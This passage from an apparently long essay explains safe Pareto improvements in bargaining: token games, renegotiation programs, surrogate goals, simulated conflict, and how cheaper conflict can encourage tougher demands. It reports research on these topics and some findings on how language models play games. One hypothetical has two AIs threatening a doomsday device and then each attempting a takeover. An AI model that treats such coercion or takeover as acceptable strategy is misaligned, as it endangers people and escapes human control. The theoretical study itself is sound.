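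The story around a game can matter even more. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed results for older models from published charts. In those results, GPT-4 never cooperated in Chicken when the prompt described a business meeting, but cooperated 99% of the time when the prompt described friends looking for a compromise.

Newer models that reason before answering seem less sensitive to a prompt's wording. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) used 12 versions of a prompt for matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Once the payoffs favoured one action, the wording made a statistically detectable difference in only 3 of 42 comparisons, about what chance would produce. But matching pennies has only one equilibrium. A game like Chicken would be a harder test, because it has several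 equilibria and the wording could determine who gives way.

A principal could test its own delegate on many pairs of isomorphic games before relying on it. The principal also has some control over whether the assumption holds, since a delegate could translate every game into a standard form before choosing, much like the delegates with the book.

### How hard it is to find an improvement

The first step in finding new instructions like the parliaments' is to remove the dominated actions, which is quick. The second is to match the remaining game to a part of the full game where every corresponding outcome is at least as good for everyone. In the desert example, that was the part without armies.

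Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether such a match exists is *NP-complete*, even with two players. A proposed match is easy to check, but no known method of finding one stays fast as the games grow. The problem resembles finding a copy of a small network inside a larger one.

The result applies when the principals have a full table of payoffs and nobody knows anything about the delegates beyond the two assumptions. The problem is much easier if few actions remain after the dominated ones are removed. If the two players have *m* actions in total and *l* remain, the search takes on the order of *m*<sup>*l*</sup> steps. With 20 actions, that is 160,000 steps if 4 remain and about 10 trillion if 10 remain.

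The problem also becomes easy if the delegates can choose among symbolic actions, which the principals then translate into real ones. In the running example, the principals could tell their delegates to play as usual but to share the prize if both demand all of it. When choosing what to demand, the delegates must still act as if they would each lose 3 if both demanded everything.

### Comparing games without predicting them

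Similar reasoning can help an outsider choose which game others should play. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) give an example with three versions of Chicken:

1. The first version contains a dominated action. Removing it produces the second version, so players should treat these two alike.
2. Doubling every payoff in the second version and adding 4 produces the third, so players should treat these two alike as well.
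3. Whatever would happen in the first version, the corresponding outcome therefore happens in the third, where both players get more.

The outsider can recommend the third version without knowing who would swerve in any of them.

More elaborate assumptions can make such comparisons hard. Confirming that one game is a safe improvement on another requires ruling out every pattern of play that fits the assumptions but makes somebody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that this problem is co-NP-complete in general, so probably no fast method always works. Linking comparisons step by step, as in the example, can miss valid conclusions.

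They also identify a condition under which the step-by-step method quickly finds every valid conclusion. Roughly, it must be possible to rank each game's outcomes so that, if the assumptions allow a low outcome in the first game with a high one in the second, and a high outcome in the first with a low one in the second, they also allow the two high outcomes together.

The two original assumptions meet this condition. So does a more cautious assumption about games in which both players want to coordinate on the same outcome but one action is safer. If a change to the payoffs only makes the riskier action more attractive, anyone who would have chosen it before should still choose it. Principals could use such one-way assumptions when two games are similar but not identical in structure.

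This also explains why finding new instructions for delegates is hard. The principals have an enormous number of possible games to choose from. But if they had a short list, they could quickly check each game under these simple assumptions.

### Playing with slips of paper

New instructions help only if the other side can tell that a delegate will follow them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, developed a method that needs no delegates. The players first agree what they will really do after each possible result of a *token game*, a symbolic copy of the real one. They then play the token game. Each writes an action on a slip of paper, and they turn the slips over together.

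In their example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. If one sends its navy and the other only announces a claim, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. If both only announce claims, they share control and get 2 each. If both send their navies, they go to war and lose 10 each. If both expect to get 5, no deal can satisfy them, because their payoffs never add up to more than 7.

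A total of 7 is possible only if both countries also claim the part of the seaway that clearly belongs to the other, which neither would do by default. The winner then gets 8 and the loser −1. The token game assigns these payoffs by lottery. The country that wins the token game has a two-thirds chance of 8 and a one-third chance of −1, an average of 5, while the loser averages 2 instead of 0.

The rule is that a default payoff of *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2, so joint control is now worth 3.2 to each country. (The published table gives −5.5 for the war, but this rule gives −4, which the countries could produce by tossing a coin between war and joint control.)

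### Chicken with Concede

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the players pay each other as well. In their version of Chicken, the second player has an extra action, Concede.

| | Second dares | Second swerves | Second concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| First swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The second player always does better by swerving than by conceding, so nobody expects it to concede. But the players get a total of 8 if it concedes and at most 6 otherwise. The token game makes the extra 2 available by having the second player concede and the first player compensate it.

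| Result of the token game | Original payoffs | What the players really do | Payment to the second player | Final payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | Second concedes | 3 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | Second concedes | 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | Second concedes | 4 | 4, 4 |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | None | −2, −2 on average |

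Each payoff *v* in the original game becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5 in the token game, so the incentives are the same. In the original game, daring is worthwhile if the other player dares less than one sixth of the time. In the token game, a player whose opponent dares with probability *p* averages 5 − 7*p* by daring and 4 − *p* by swerving, so the threshold is again one sixth.

The players can't abolish the penalty for mutual daring, because that would change the incentives, and the original game would no longer be a guide to how they will play. They also can't shrink it much further. A player that would have won 5 must still get 5, which leaves at most 3 for the loser. Any rule that treats both players alike must therefore multiply payoffs by at least 0.5, so the penalty for mutual daring is at least 2.

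The winner still gets 5, but now leads the loser by 2 instead of 4. Against a player that swerves, daring now brings 1 more than swerving, instead of 2 more.

The improvement depends heavily on the players treating the two games alike. If both players would swerve for fear of losing 9 but are willing to risk losing 2, each gets −2 instead of the 3 they would have had by default. Han and colleagues' results make this a real concern for some language models.

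### When a token game can help

Whether an improvement exists depends on what the players can commit to. In the table, the remaining outcomes are those left after removing dominated actions. An outcome is efficient if nothing the players could do, including using lotteries, would make one of them better off without making another worse off.

| What the players can add to a token game | When a safe improvement exists |
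|---|---|
| Nothing (two players) | Always if no remaining outcome is efficient, and never if two with different payoffs are. With exactly one, it depends on the details. |
| Burning money (two players) | If no remaining outcome is efficient, or if only one pair of payoffs is, and it contains the highest payoff left for a player who could also get less. |
| Payments to each other | If no remaining outcome has the highest total in the full game. Otherwise, some player must get the same payoff in every remaining outcome that has this total, and it must be the player's best or worst remaining payoff but not the only one. |
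| Payments to an outsider | Almost always. The exception is when all remaining outcomes have the same total and no removed outcome has a higher one. |

An efficient outcome's payoffs cannot change, because raising one player's payoff would lower another's. To preserve the game's structure, each player's payoffs must also change by a rule of the form *mv* + *b*, where *v* is the original payoff. If two different payoffs for a player stay the same, the rule must leave all of that player's payoffs unchanged.

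Burning money helps when the players can't raise one payoff without also raising another that has to stay the same. In one example, the players want to turn payoffs of 4 and 0 into 5 and 0, but the closest they can get directly is 5 and 5, so the second player destroys the 5 it gains. If no ordinary token game can improve on the original game, money burning can help only one of the two players.

The running example is a difficult case because its three peaceful outcomes are all efficient and all total 2, so neither burning money nor paying each other helps. The parliaments could improve on it because they had harmless demands available and could change what their commissions cared about.

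An outsider can also help in the running example, even if the players keep their own goals. The players create a security, a contract that pays its holder 8 if both demand everything in the token game. In that case they actually share the prize and each pays the holder 4, so each ends up at −3, just as if they had fought. They sell the security to the outsider beforehand and split the proceeds.

Suppose the buyer expects each player to demand everything 25% of the time. The security then pays out one time in 16 and is worth 0.5, so each player receives 0.25. If the buyer is right, the players average 1 each, the most the prize can give them, instead of 0.75.

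The buyer is making an ordinary bet and may lose money. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also need three safeguards:

- The players must not commit to aggressive play before the sale, which would raise the price.
- The buyer must have no way to influence the game.
- The players must not learn anything about each other from the price, so an escrow account holds the money until they have played.

If no buyer is willing to put a probability on a fight, two separate pairs of players could swap their securities.

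### 350,000 random games

Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared these methods on random two-player games, 50,000 of each size from 3×3 to 9×9. They drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1. The table combines the results for all sizes.

| Method | Games with a safe improvement | Games where both players can gain | Games with an improvement if more actions count as dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed deal | 7.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
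| One fixed deal with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% | 13.8% |
| New instructions for delegates | 6.4% | 6.4% | 8.5% |
| New instructions with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 18.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 13.5% |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 16.4% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 51.6% |

In the last column, an action also counts as dominated if a random mixture of other actions beats it. This leaves fewer outcomes to improve on and usually makes improvements more common.

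Token games with payments do far better than the other methods by the first measure. But in 33% of all games, they can benefit only one player and leave the other no better or worse off. This still counts as a safe Pareto improvement, though a player that gains nothing has little reason to take part. If both players must gain, the share of games falls to 13.3%, only slightly above the 12.1% for new instructions with payments.

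Random games may also be a poor guide to bargaining. When two agents divide something of fixed value, every peaceful outcome tends to have the same total payoff, as in the running example. Payments between the agents achieve nothing when the totals are equal, but random payoffs almost never produce such ties. The experiment also did not include an outside buyer, who can help in nearly every game if the players can find one.

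Despite the NP-completeness result, an ordinary search method could find improvements in games of these sizes, and the whole experiment took about 17 hours on a laptop. However, real disputes rarely come with a payoff table, and players may still disagree about which improvement to choose.

### What the players must commit to

Each method requires a different kind of trust. A parliament that agrees to new instructions has to believe the other side's commission will really treat a harmless demand as a disaster. For that, it needs to see clearly how the commission makes decisions, which is often impossible when the decision-makers are people.

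Token games need much less, because an observer can check afterwards whether the players did what they had promised for the result on the slips. Cryptography can replace the slips by locking in each choice before the other player sees it, and can provide a coin toss that neither side can rig. Courts or the fear of a bad reputation can then enforce the agreement.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) also consider promises not to use certain actions. These promises are equally easy to check, but deciding whether any such promise would be a safe improvement is again NP-complete. If players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they can agree to replace any inefficient outcome with a better one. This works in the running example, but a player can seldom prove what it would have done. A player already known to be waiting for a forthcoming paper's advice, for example, could prove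 it.

Some of these promises are hard to keep because, as with some threats, both sides would rather drop them. In the token version of Chicken, the players have promised that if both dare, they will run a 5/12 risk of losing 9 each. Once both have dared, they would prefer that the second player concede and that they split the 8 equally. If everyone expects this, daring in the token game is always better than swerving, so both players dare and get 4. A player who would have won 5 in the original game is now worse off, so the improvement is no longer safe.

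An outside buyer makes this kind of backtracking harder. Unlike the third party in Schelling's house bet, the holder of the security is already owed 8 and has no reason to accept less, although the players might be unable to pay.

None of these commitments fixes anyone's values. The parliaments change what their commissions aim for in a single dispute, and players in a token game still pursue their own goals. The players bind themselves only to certain actions and payments, and are free once they have carried these out. But they calculate the payments from what each outcome is worth to them when they sign. If a player comes to value the outcomes differently before the game, the token game may no longer have the same structure as the real one, and the players would need to work out new terms.

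## Programs that renegotiate a failed bargain

Token games and new instructions for delegates both require the two sides to agree on an improvement before they play. Bargaining programs might not need this agreement. Each side could write its own program, and the programs could search for a better outcome if their demands clashed. They could still open with demands as tough as before, because a demand wouldn't have to be final to be credible.

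Researchers study this possibility with *program games*, in which the players submit programs at the same time. Each program reads the other's code and chooses an action, so it works as a commitment that can depend on the other side's commitment. In 1984 Preston McAfee described a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they both cooperate, and neither could do better with a different program.

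### Two assistants arrange a meeting

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask what happens when players misjudge each other's programs. In their Scheduling Game, two people have their AI assistants schedule a meeting. The meeting happens only if both assistants pick the same slot.

| What the assistants pick | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
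|---|---|---|
| Both pick slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both pick slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both pick slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They pick different slots | 0 | 0 |

The assistants can read each other's code and still fail to arrange a meeting. Suppose Ann expects Ben to submit a program that picks slot 1 if her code is exactly "always slot 1", and slot 2 otherwise. This would be sensible, since it takes advantage of programs that give way but avoids a clash with one that never will. Ann's best reply is "always slot 1". If she thinks Ben will submit this program with probability *q* and "always slot 2" otherwise, she expects 3*q* from insisting on slot 1 and 1 from settling for slot 2, so she insists when *q* is above one third. Ben may reason the same way about Ann and submit "always slot 2", in which case they don't meet.

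Both players have chosen the best program given their beliefs. DiGiovanni and colleagues require only this, and call it a *subjective equilibrium*. In an ordinary equilibrium, the players' beliefs would also have to be correct, which would rule out this clash.

Ann could avoid the clash by having her program give way whenever it meets an incompatible demand, but then Ben could safely demand whatever he liked.

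### The program, line by line

A renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining program, called its *default*, which can be as tough as its owner likes. It also contains a *renegotiation function*, a table that assigns to every possible result a replacement that leaves nobody worse off. Ann's program runs as follows:

1. Check whether Ben's program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run Ann's default against it and stop.
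2. Work out what the two defaults would do against each other. Here, Ann's picks slot 1 and Ben's picks slot 2, so they wouldn't meet.
3. Look up this result in both tables. If it wastes something, the tables can list a better replacement.
4. If both tables list the same replacement, play Ann's part of it. If they both list slot 3, for example, pick slot 3.
5. If the tables list different replacements, play Ann's part of the original result, which is slot 1.

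With slot 3 in both tables, Ann and Ben each get 1 instead of 0. Renegotiation leaves an efficient result unchanged. For example, if Ben's default had given way to Ann's, they would still have met in slot 1 and Ann would have got 3.

When both players use the same table, renegotiation is a safe Pareto improvement on any pair of defaults. Oesterheld noticed a gap in the theory of such improvements: even if new instructions are better for everyone than the original ones, a player might do better still with a third set. DiGiovanni suggests closing the gap with improvements that, like renegotiation, work for every possible starting program. If Ann thinks of a better bargaining program, she can make it her default and renegotiate on top of it.

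To see whether Ann would want to do this, DiGiovanni and colleagues compare her default alone with the renegotiation program built around it:

- If Ben's program doesn't renegotiate, Ann's program runs its default. She gets the same payoff as before, provided that Ben's program doesn't treat hers differently for being willing to renegotiate.
- If Ben's program renegotiates but its table lists a different replacement, the original result stands, and she again gets the same payoff.
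- If both tables list the same replacement, she gets at least as much as before.

Ann therefore expects to do at least as well by renegotiating. By assumption, she also renegotiates when she expects to do equally well either way.

### Accepting more than one replacement

The weak point is that both tables must list the same replacement. The model allows shared lotteries, so Ann and Ben could replace a failed meeting with a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each on average. If Ann's table lists the coin toss and Ben's lists slot 3, they don't meet, even though both would prefer either replacement to no meeting. Oesterheld and Conitzer had identified this *selection problem* for safe Pareto improvements in general.

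DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of the problem by letting each program accept a set of outcomes. If the two sets overlap, a *selection function* picks an outcome from the overlap that the players can't improve on within it. If the sets don't overlap, the original result stands.

For example, Ann might accept any outcome that gives Ben at most 1, while Ben accepts any outcome that gives Ann at most 1. The best outcome they both accept gives each of them 1, so they meet in slot 3. If Ben also accepts slot 1, they meet there instead, and Ann gets 3. Ann's set of acceptable outcomes therefore protects her if Ben is demanding and still lets her get a better deal if he is generous.

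If the players' sets have only one outcome in common, every selection function picks that outcome. Players can therefore reach the same results under any selection function by adjusting their sets, and DiGiovanni and colleagues conclude that nobody has a reason to insist on a particular one. Ann and Ben still have to use the same function, much as they have to write their programs in the same language.

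A fixed set can still harm its owner. Suppose Ann accepts a lottery that gives her and Ben an 80% chance of meeting in slot 1 and a 20% chance of not meeting. The lottery is worth 2.4 to her and 0.8 to him. If she also accepts slot 3, her payoff rises from 0 to 1 when Ben accepts slot 3 but not the lottery. But if he accepts both, her payoff could fall from 2.4 to 1, because he prefers slot 3 and the selection function might pick it.

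Ann can avoid this risk by making her set conditional on Ben's. Her program reads how Ben's program chooses its set, works out what would happen without slot 3, and adds slot 3 only if she would otherwise get nothing.

### The Pareto meet minimum

Conditional sets let DiGiovanni and colleagues guarantee each player a minimum payoff. Among the efficient outcomes of a game, one is the worst for Ann and another is the worst for Ben. The *Pareto meet minimum* gives each player the payoff from their own worst efficient outcome. For player *i*, it is

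*m*ᵢ = min *u*ᵢ(*a*), taken over all efficient outcomes *a*.

In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Among these, Ann does worst in slot 2, where she gets 1, and Ben does worst in slot 1, where he also gets 1. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore 1 each, the same payoffs as meeting in slot 3.

In the contest over the prize, each agent's worst efficient outcome is to yield and get 0. The minimum is therefore 0 each. The agents could reach it by leaving the prize unclaimed, which would leave each of them 3 better off than a fight would. In general, no player ends up worse off than if they had given in completely.

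Under the assumptions discussed below, the theorem shows that for any subjective equilibrium in which a player gets less than this minimum, the same beliefs also support one in which both players get at least the minimum. The players reach it by adding certain outcomes to their sets, without having to agree on one improvement beforehand.

The outcomes that Ann adds depend on what would happen if she didn't add any. If Ben would get less than his minimum, she adds outcomes that give him exactly that minimum. Otherwise, she adds outcomes that leave his payoff unchanged. Either way, the added outcomes must give her at least her own minimum and no less than she would have got without them. DiGiovanni and colleagues call these outcomes Ann's *Pareto meet projection*. Ben's projection follows the same rule with the roles reversed.

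| Ann's and Ben's payoffs without any additions | Outcomes Ann adds | Outcomes Ben adds | Outcome they both add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 for Ben, 1 to 3 for Ann | 1 for Ann, 1 to 3 for Ben | 1, 1 |
| 2.4, 0.8 | 1 for Ben, 2.4 to 3 for Ann | 2.4 for Ann, 1 to 1.6 for Ben | 2.4, 1 |
| 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 for Ben, 1.5 to 2.5 for Ann | 1.5 for Ann, 1.5 to 2.5 for Ben | 1.5, 1.5 |

The last row shows a limit of the method. Ann and Ben could get 2 each from a coin toss, but both are already above the minimum, so their additions don't help them.

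The proof checks that Ann can't lose by adding these outcomes, whichever program she faces:

1. If Ben's set contains none of the added outcomes, nothing changes.
2. If it contains some of them and the programs would otherwise have failed to agree, the new result is one of the added outcomes. All of these are at least as good for Ann as the old result.
3. If the programs would have agreed anyway, the additions are at least as good for both players as the old agreement. The theorem requires a selection function that never responds to such additions by picking something worse for either player.

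The same reasoning applies to Ben. Once both have made their additions, their sets overlap at an outcome that gives each at least the minimum. The result also holds for more than two players.

The economist Matthew Rabin showed that talking before a game guarantees players this minimum if they know each other's strategies. Talk doesn't guarantee it without that knowledge, but renegotiation programs can, even when the players have misjudged each other. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that Yudkowsky's method of working down a list of compromises also gives players at least the minimum if everyone uses it. But Yudkowsky didn't prove that each player would choose to use it.

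### Why the guarantee isn't higher

A guarantee of 1 each is only half of what Ann and Ben could get from a coin toss. Ann could add the toss to her set, but Ben would then have a reason to stop accepting slot 1, which gives him only 1. If he stopped, Ann would lose her chance of getting 3. She avoids giving him this incentive by adding only outcomes that give him 1.

If Ann is nearly certain that Ben will accept slot 1, her best choice is to refuse anything that gives him more than 1. Ben may be just as confident that Ann will accept slot 2. They then each get 1, although each expected 3.

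More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help. Suppose the programs renegotiate ten times and must improve on the previous result each time. Ann expects Ben to end up accepting a deal worth 2.9 to her and 1.1 to him, so she plans to raise her offer to him by only 0.01 per round, from 1 to 1.1. Ben expects the same of Ann and plans the same raises. The result improves in every round, but they finish with just 1.1 each. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds, some beliefs that fit their assumptions can keep the players this close to the minimum, or closer.

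So programs that renegotiate can prevent the worst outcomes without making any agent less greedy. In the contest over the prize, two agents that demand everything would each get 0 instead of −3, and an agent that demands everything from one that yields would still get 2.

### Reading code and choosing at the same time

The theorem assumes that players can read each other's programs exactly and check that the programs have the right structure. Contracts that run automatically on a blockchain might come close to meeting this assumption, as might climate laws that bind a country only if other countries pass suitable laws of their own. It would be much harder to check a large neural network's bargaining policy in this way.

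Ann also needs to know how Ben's program would have responded to a different program, to tell whether its default demand is tougher because she is willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni wants to find out whether a surrogate goal could make this check unnecessary. If Ben gave his AI a surrogate goal and left all the bargaining to it, Ann might only need to verify the AI's goals.

The players must also know each other's payoffs, but according to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, the result can probably be extended to players with private information.

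The argument also assumes that the players choose their programs independently. If Ann announces her program first, Ben can react to it, and her willingness to renegotiate might reveal something about her position. Two copies of the same AI could violate the assumption even if they chose at the same moment, because each copy's choice would be evidence about the other's. The argument still works if the copies ignore this evidence, as they would if they followed causal decision theory.

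DiGiovanni reports that, in unpublished work, the core of the argument doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous choice. This needs more careful checking, because an agent that moves first may be able to influence what others commit to.

### A fallback that invites tougher bargaining

The most doubtful assumption is that nobody will punish a player for being willing to renegotiate. The theorem requires Ann to be certain that her additions won't lead Ben's program to remove anything from its set. The original justification was that Ben has no reason to remove anything, because none of her additions would make him better off at her expense.

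But DiGiovanni, crediting Lukas Finnveden, reports a flaw in the paper's second algorithm, which uses conditional sets. The algorithm offers the fallback to any counterpart that uses the same kind of program, however aggressively that counterpart renegotiates.

The Scheduling Game shows how this can hurt Ann. Suppose their defaults clash and Ann's program accepts only slot 1 as a replacement. If Ben knows this, he does best to accept slot 1 too, since he gets 1 instead of 0. But if Ben expects Ann to have added the fallback, he can leave slot 1 out of his set and accept only outcomes that give Ann exactly 1. Ann's program finds that they would otherwise not meet, so it adds slot 3, and they meet there. Ben still gets 1, but Ann's payoff falls from 3 to 1.

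The fallback is exactly as good for Ben as giving in completely. Making it no better was supposed to keep him from taking advantage of it, but because it is also no worse, he can hold out for more at no risk. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but Ann now has less reason to believe one of them.

Ann could repair this by offering the fallback only if Ben's program doesn't bargain harder against programs that offer one. If Ben left out slot 1 to exploit the fallback, he would lose it and get 0. DiGiovanni thinks such a condition should be straightforward to add, but researchers still need to confirm formally that it works. The condition would also make the guarantee depend even more on knowing how Ben's program would have behaved in other circumstances.

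Ben might also respond to cruder information, such as whether Ann's program renegotiates at all, perhaps because he fears that she could exploit a program that responds to the details of hers. For example, he could submit a program that doesn't renegotiate, accepts slot 1 against a plain "always slot 1", and insists on slot 2 against any program that renegotiates. Ann would then lose 3 by being willing to renegotiate. She gains only 1 when renegotiation turns a failed meeting into a meeting in slot 3, so she would need to expect that to happen more than three times as often as she faces a program like Ben's.

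### Simulated conflict

The replacement for a failed bargain doesn't have to be a compromise. In *simulated conflict*, the two sides bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and accept its result. A lottery with the same odds as the war would also work.

In the running example, suppose each agent has an even chance of winning the prize of 2 in a fight and loses 4 by fighting. Each agent then averages the usual −3 from a real fight and 1 from a simulated one. If the first agent would win 75% of the time, a real fight is worth −2.5 to it and −3.5 to the second agent, while a simulated one is worth 1.5 and 0.5. The stronger agent keeps its advantage, so it has less reason to object than it would to an equal split. The agents also don't have to agree on what would be fair.

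The parties still have to agree on the simulation. In an example from *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, one party accepts only a lottery that matches its chance of winning the war, and the other accepts only a different lottery, such as one with even odds. A realistic simulation might solve this selection problem, but only if both sides reveal enough about their strength to make it accurate.

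The replacement can even be a real conflict, as long as it is less destructive. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. The first demands a 50% share for its own values. The second demands 80% for its values and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but when the demands clash, both programs propose that each AI try to take over without using a doomsday device. Both AIs prefer this to the device going off.

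Neither AI has softened its demand. If the first AI's program gave way, the second would still get its 80%. If the first AI refused and its program didn't renegotiate, the second would still set off the device.

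## Whether cheaper conflict rewards tougher demands

Surrogate goals, token games and renegotiation programs make failed bargains less destructive, but their designers try to leave everyone's demands as they were. DiGiovanni argues that higher demands would clash more often and lower ones would make an agent easier to exploit. A stubborn agent therefore still takes the whole prize from one that yields, and it may do better than before because it loses less when it meets another stubborn agent.

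People insured against a loss take less care to avoid it, which economists call *moral hazard*. Similarly, an agent that expects conflict to do it little harm has less reason to keep its demands modest.

### Cutting the cost of a clash from 3 to 1

This illustrative calculation uses the running example and doesn't come from a published model. When stubborn agents and yielders compete and each side loses 3 in a clash, selection settles at 25% stubborn agents and an average payoff of 0.75. Suppose that 2 of the 3 is damage from the other side and 1 is the loss from an agent's own fighting. If every agent adopts a surrogate goal that moves the damage to a harmless target, each side loses only 1 in a clash.

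The average payoff rises at once to 0.875. One meeting in 16 is still a clash, but a clash now leaves each side 2 worse off than sharing would, instead of 4. Stubborn agents get all of this gain. They average 1.25, while yielders still average 0.75, so stubborn agents spread.

When a fraction *p* of the population is stubborn, a stubborn agent now averages 2 − 3*p* and a yielder averages 1 − *p*. These are equal at *p* = 50%, where one meeting in four is a clash and everyone averages 0.5. Each clash does half as much harm as before, but there are four times as many.

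In general, if each side loses *c* in a clash, the share of stubborn agents settles at 1/(1 + *c*) and the average payoff at *c*/(1 + *c*). If *c* is zero, the whole population becomes stubborn.

| Each side's payoff from a clash | Stubborn share after selection | Meetings that are clashes | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 25% | 6% | 0.75 |
| −1 | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 67% | 44% | 0.33 |
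| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Making clashes somewhat less damaging therefore leaves the population worse off in the long run than not changing them. The population ends up better off than with full-scale fights only if each side gets more than 0.75 from a clash.

In the worst row, both sides get 0, which is also the minimum that renegotiation programs guarantee in this game. The programs may do better, but the theorem behind that guarantee compares results for given demands. It doesn't cover what happens if less damaging clashes make tough demands more common.

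In the last row, clashes end in an equal split, as they do for the countries with unarmed commissions. Everyone demands everything and gets 1. Stubbornness is no longer an advantage, because agents without fixed values can make the same demand without risk. A stubborn agent loses nothing by accepting such an arrangement in a single dispute, but it might refuse if it foresaw that nobody would yield to it afterwards. The population also comes to depend on the arrangement, because if it broke down after everyone had become stubborn, the average payoff would drop from 1 to −3.

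Conditional refusers cope better than yielders. When the penalty for a clash is 1, they have to resist a third of full demands to deter them, rather than a fifth, but they lose only about 0.33 per encounter with a stubborn agent instead of 0.6. They also have less to fear from yielders drifting in, because yielders avoid less loss by giving way. But it takes fewer yielders to let stubborn agents back in. If refusers resist every full demand, a stubborn newcomer does better than they do once yielders pass 67% of the population, compared with 80% before.

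### Peace talks that lead to more wars

In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect in a model of international disputes. They treat destructive war as the punishment for entering a dispute. Peace talks without a mediator make war less likely at any given level of militarization. But the talks also soften the punishment, which encourages militarization and makes war more common overall.

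In this model the parties choose to arm, so the effect doesn't depend on selection among agents with fixed habits. The way the talks work does matter, however. Meirowitz and colleagues describe a form of third-party mediation that settles disputes effectively once they arise and also minimizes militarization. In theory, then, an institution can make peace more likely without rewarding the behaviour that causes disputes.

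### Raising every payoff together

The trouble in the running example comes from improving only the payoff from a clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld require an improvement to change all of a player's payoffs by the same rule, from *v* to *mv* + *b*. If this rule applies to everyone, a stubborn agent averages *m*(2 − 5*p*) + *b* and a yielder averages *m*(1 − *p*) + *b*. These are still equal at 25%, whatever *m* and *b* are, so the stubborn share doesn't change. If *m* is below 1, the gap between them shrinks, and selection moves more slowly towards the same point.

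The contest over the prize has no spare value to raise every payoff, but an outside buyer can supply some. With the security described earlier, a clash still leaves each player at −3 before the sale, and the sale adds 0.25 to every payoff. The stubborn share therefore stays at 25%, and the average payoff is 1.

However, this works only if the buyer can't tell who is stubborn. Otherwise, the buyer would pay 8 for a security from two stubborn agents and nothing for a security from any other pair. Two stubborn agents would each receive 4 in advance and then lose 3, leaving each with 1. They would effectively be splitting the prize equally, so everyone would become stubborn.

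The safeguard against aggressive commitments made before the sale doesn't help here, because an agent with visibly fixed demands is already committed when it meets the buyer.

Agents can also be stubborn about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld treated this choice in their random games as a separate bargaining problem, in which the players fall back on the original game if they can't agree. New instructions for delegates tended to create easier bargaining problems than token games did. Allowing payments generally made agreement harder, because payments let one player take more of the gain at the other's expense. A stubborn agent may therefore have the most to gain from holding out when the available tools allow the largest improvements.

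### Asking for 60% or 50%

A counterpart has less reason to join an improvement if joining makes the other side demand more. The 2026 agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two conditions that might reassure it:

- *Participation independence* means that an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if its counterpart hadn't joined.
- *Foreknowledge independence* means that an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known in advance that its counterpart wouldn't join.

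In the agenda's example, an agent demands 60% whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the counterpart would stay out. The agent satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence.

An invented example shows how this can happen. The agent can ask for either 1.2 or 1 out of a prize of 2. Every counterpart would accept an equal split. If the agent asks for 1.2, nine in ten counterparts accept 0.8, but the tenth insists on half and the two sides clash. A clash normally leaves each side with −3, but it leaves each with 0 if both have joined the improvement.

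| Situation | Agent's average | Counterpart's average |
|---|---|---|
| Agent demands 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Agent demands 60%, counterpart joins | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| Agent demands 60%, counterpart stays out | 0.78 | 0.42 |

Without the safe Pareto improvement, the agent would ask for half. With it, the agent does better to ask for 60% if it is more than about 73% sure that its counterpart will join. The counterpart faces that demand whether or not it joins, so it gains by joining, but it would have been better off if the improvement had never existed. If it stays out, there is a 10% chance of a real fight, a risk the agent would have avoided by asking for half. A safe Pareto improvement is safe relative to the demands that agents actually make, which may be higher than they would have been without it.

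Foreknowledge independence would keep the agent's demand at 50%. DiGiovanni thinks this benefits developers who give their AI such a mechanism, because if other AIs refuse to take part, the mechanism at least hasn't made conflict with them more likely. He is less sure exactly why counterparts would insist on the condition, though some researchers consider it important. He also calls the definitions of both conditions provisional, partly because they rely on a notion of an agent's "demands" that nobody has made fully precise.

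Participation independence has a firmer basis, because it holds automatically in the model by DiGiovanni and colleagues. Players in that model choose their programs independently, and a renegotiation program keeps the demands of its default. If we also assume that nobody will punish a player for being willing to renegotiate, which is still in doubt, then each player prefers renegotiation. But a player could choose a tougher default because it expects to renegotiate, so the theorem doesn't establish foreknowledge independence.

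Foreknowledge independence would also be hard to verify. If two programs can read each other's code, each can check what the other would demand from a program that doesn't renegotiate. But the code may not show what its owner would have written if their expectations had been different. The bandits have the same difficulty verifying the caravan's promise about toy guns.

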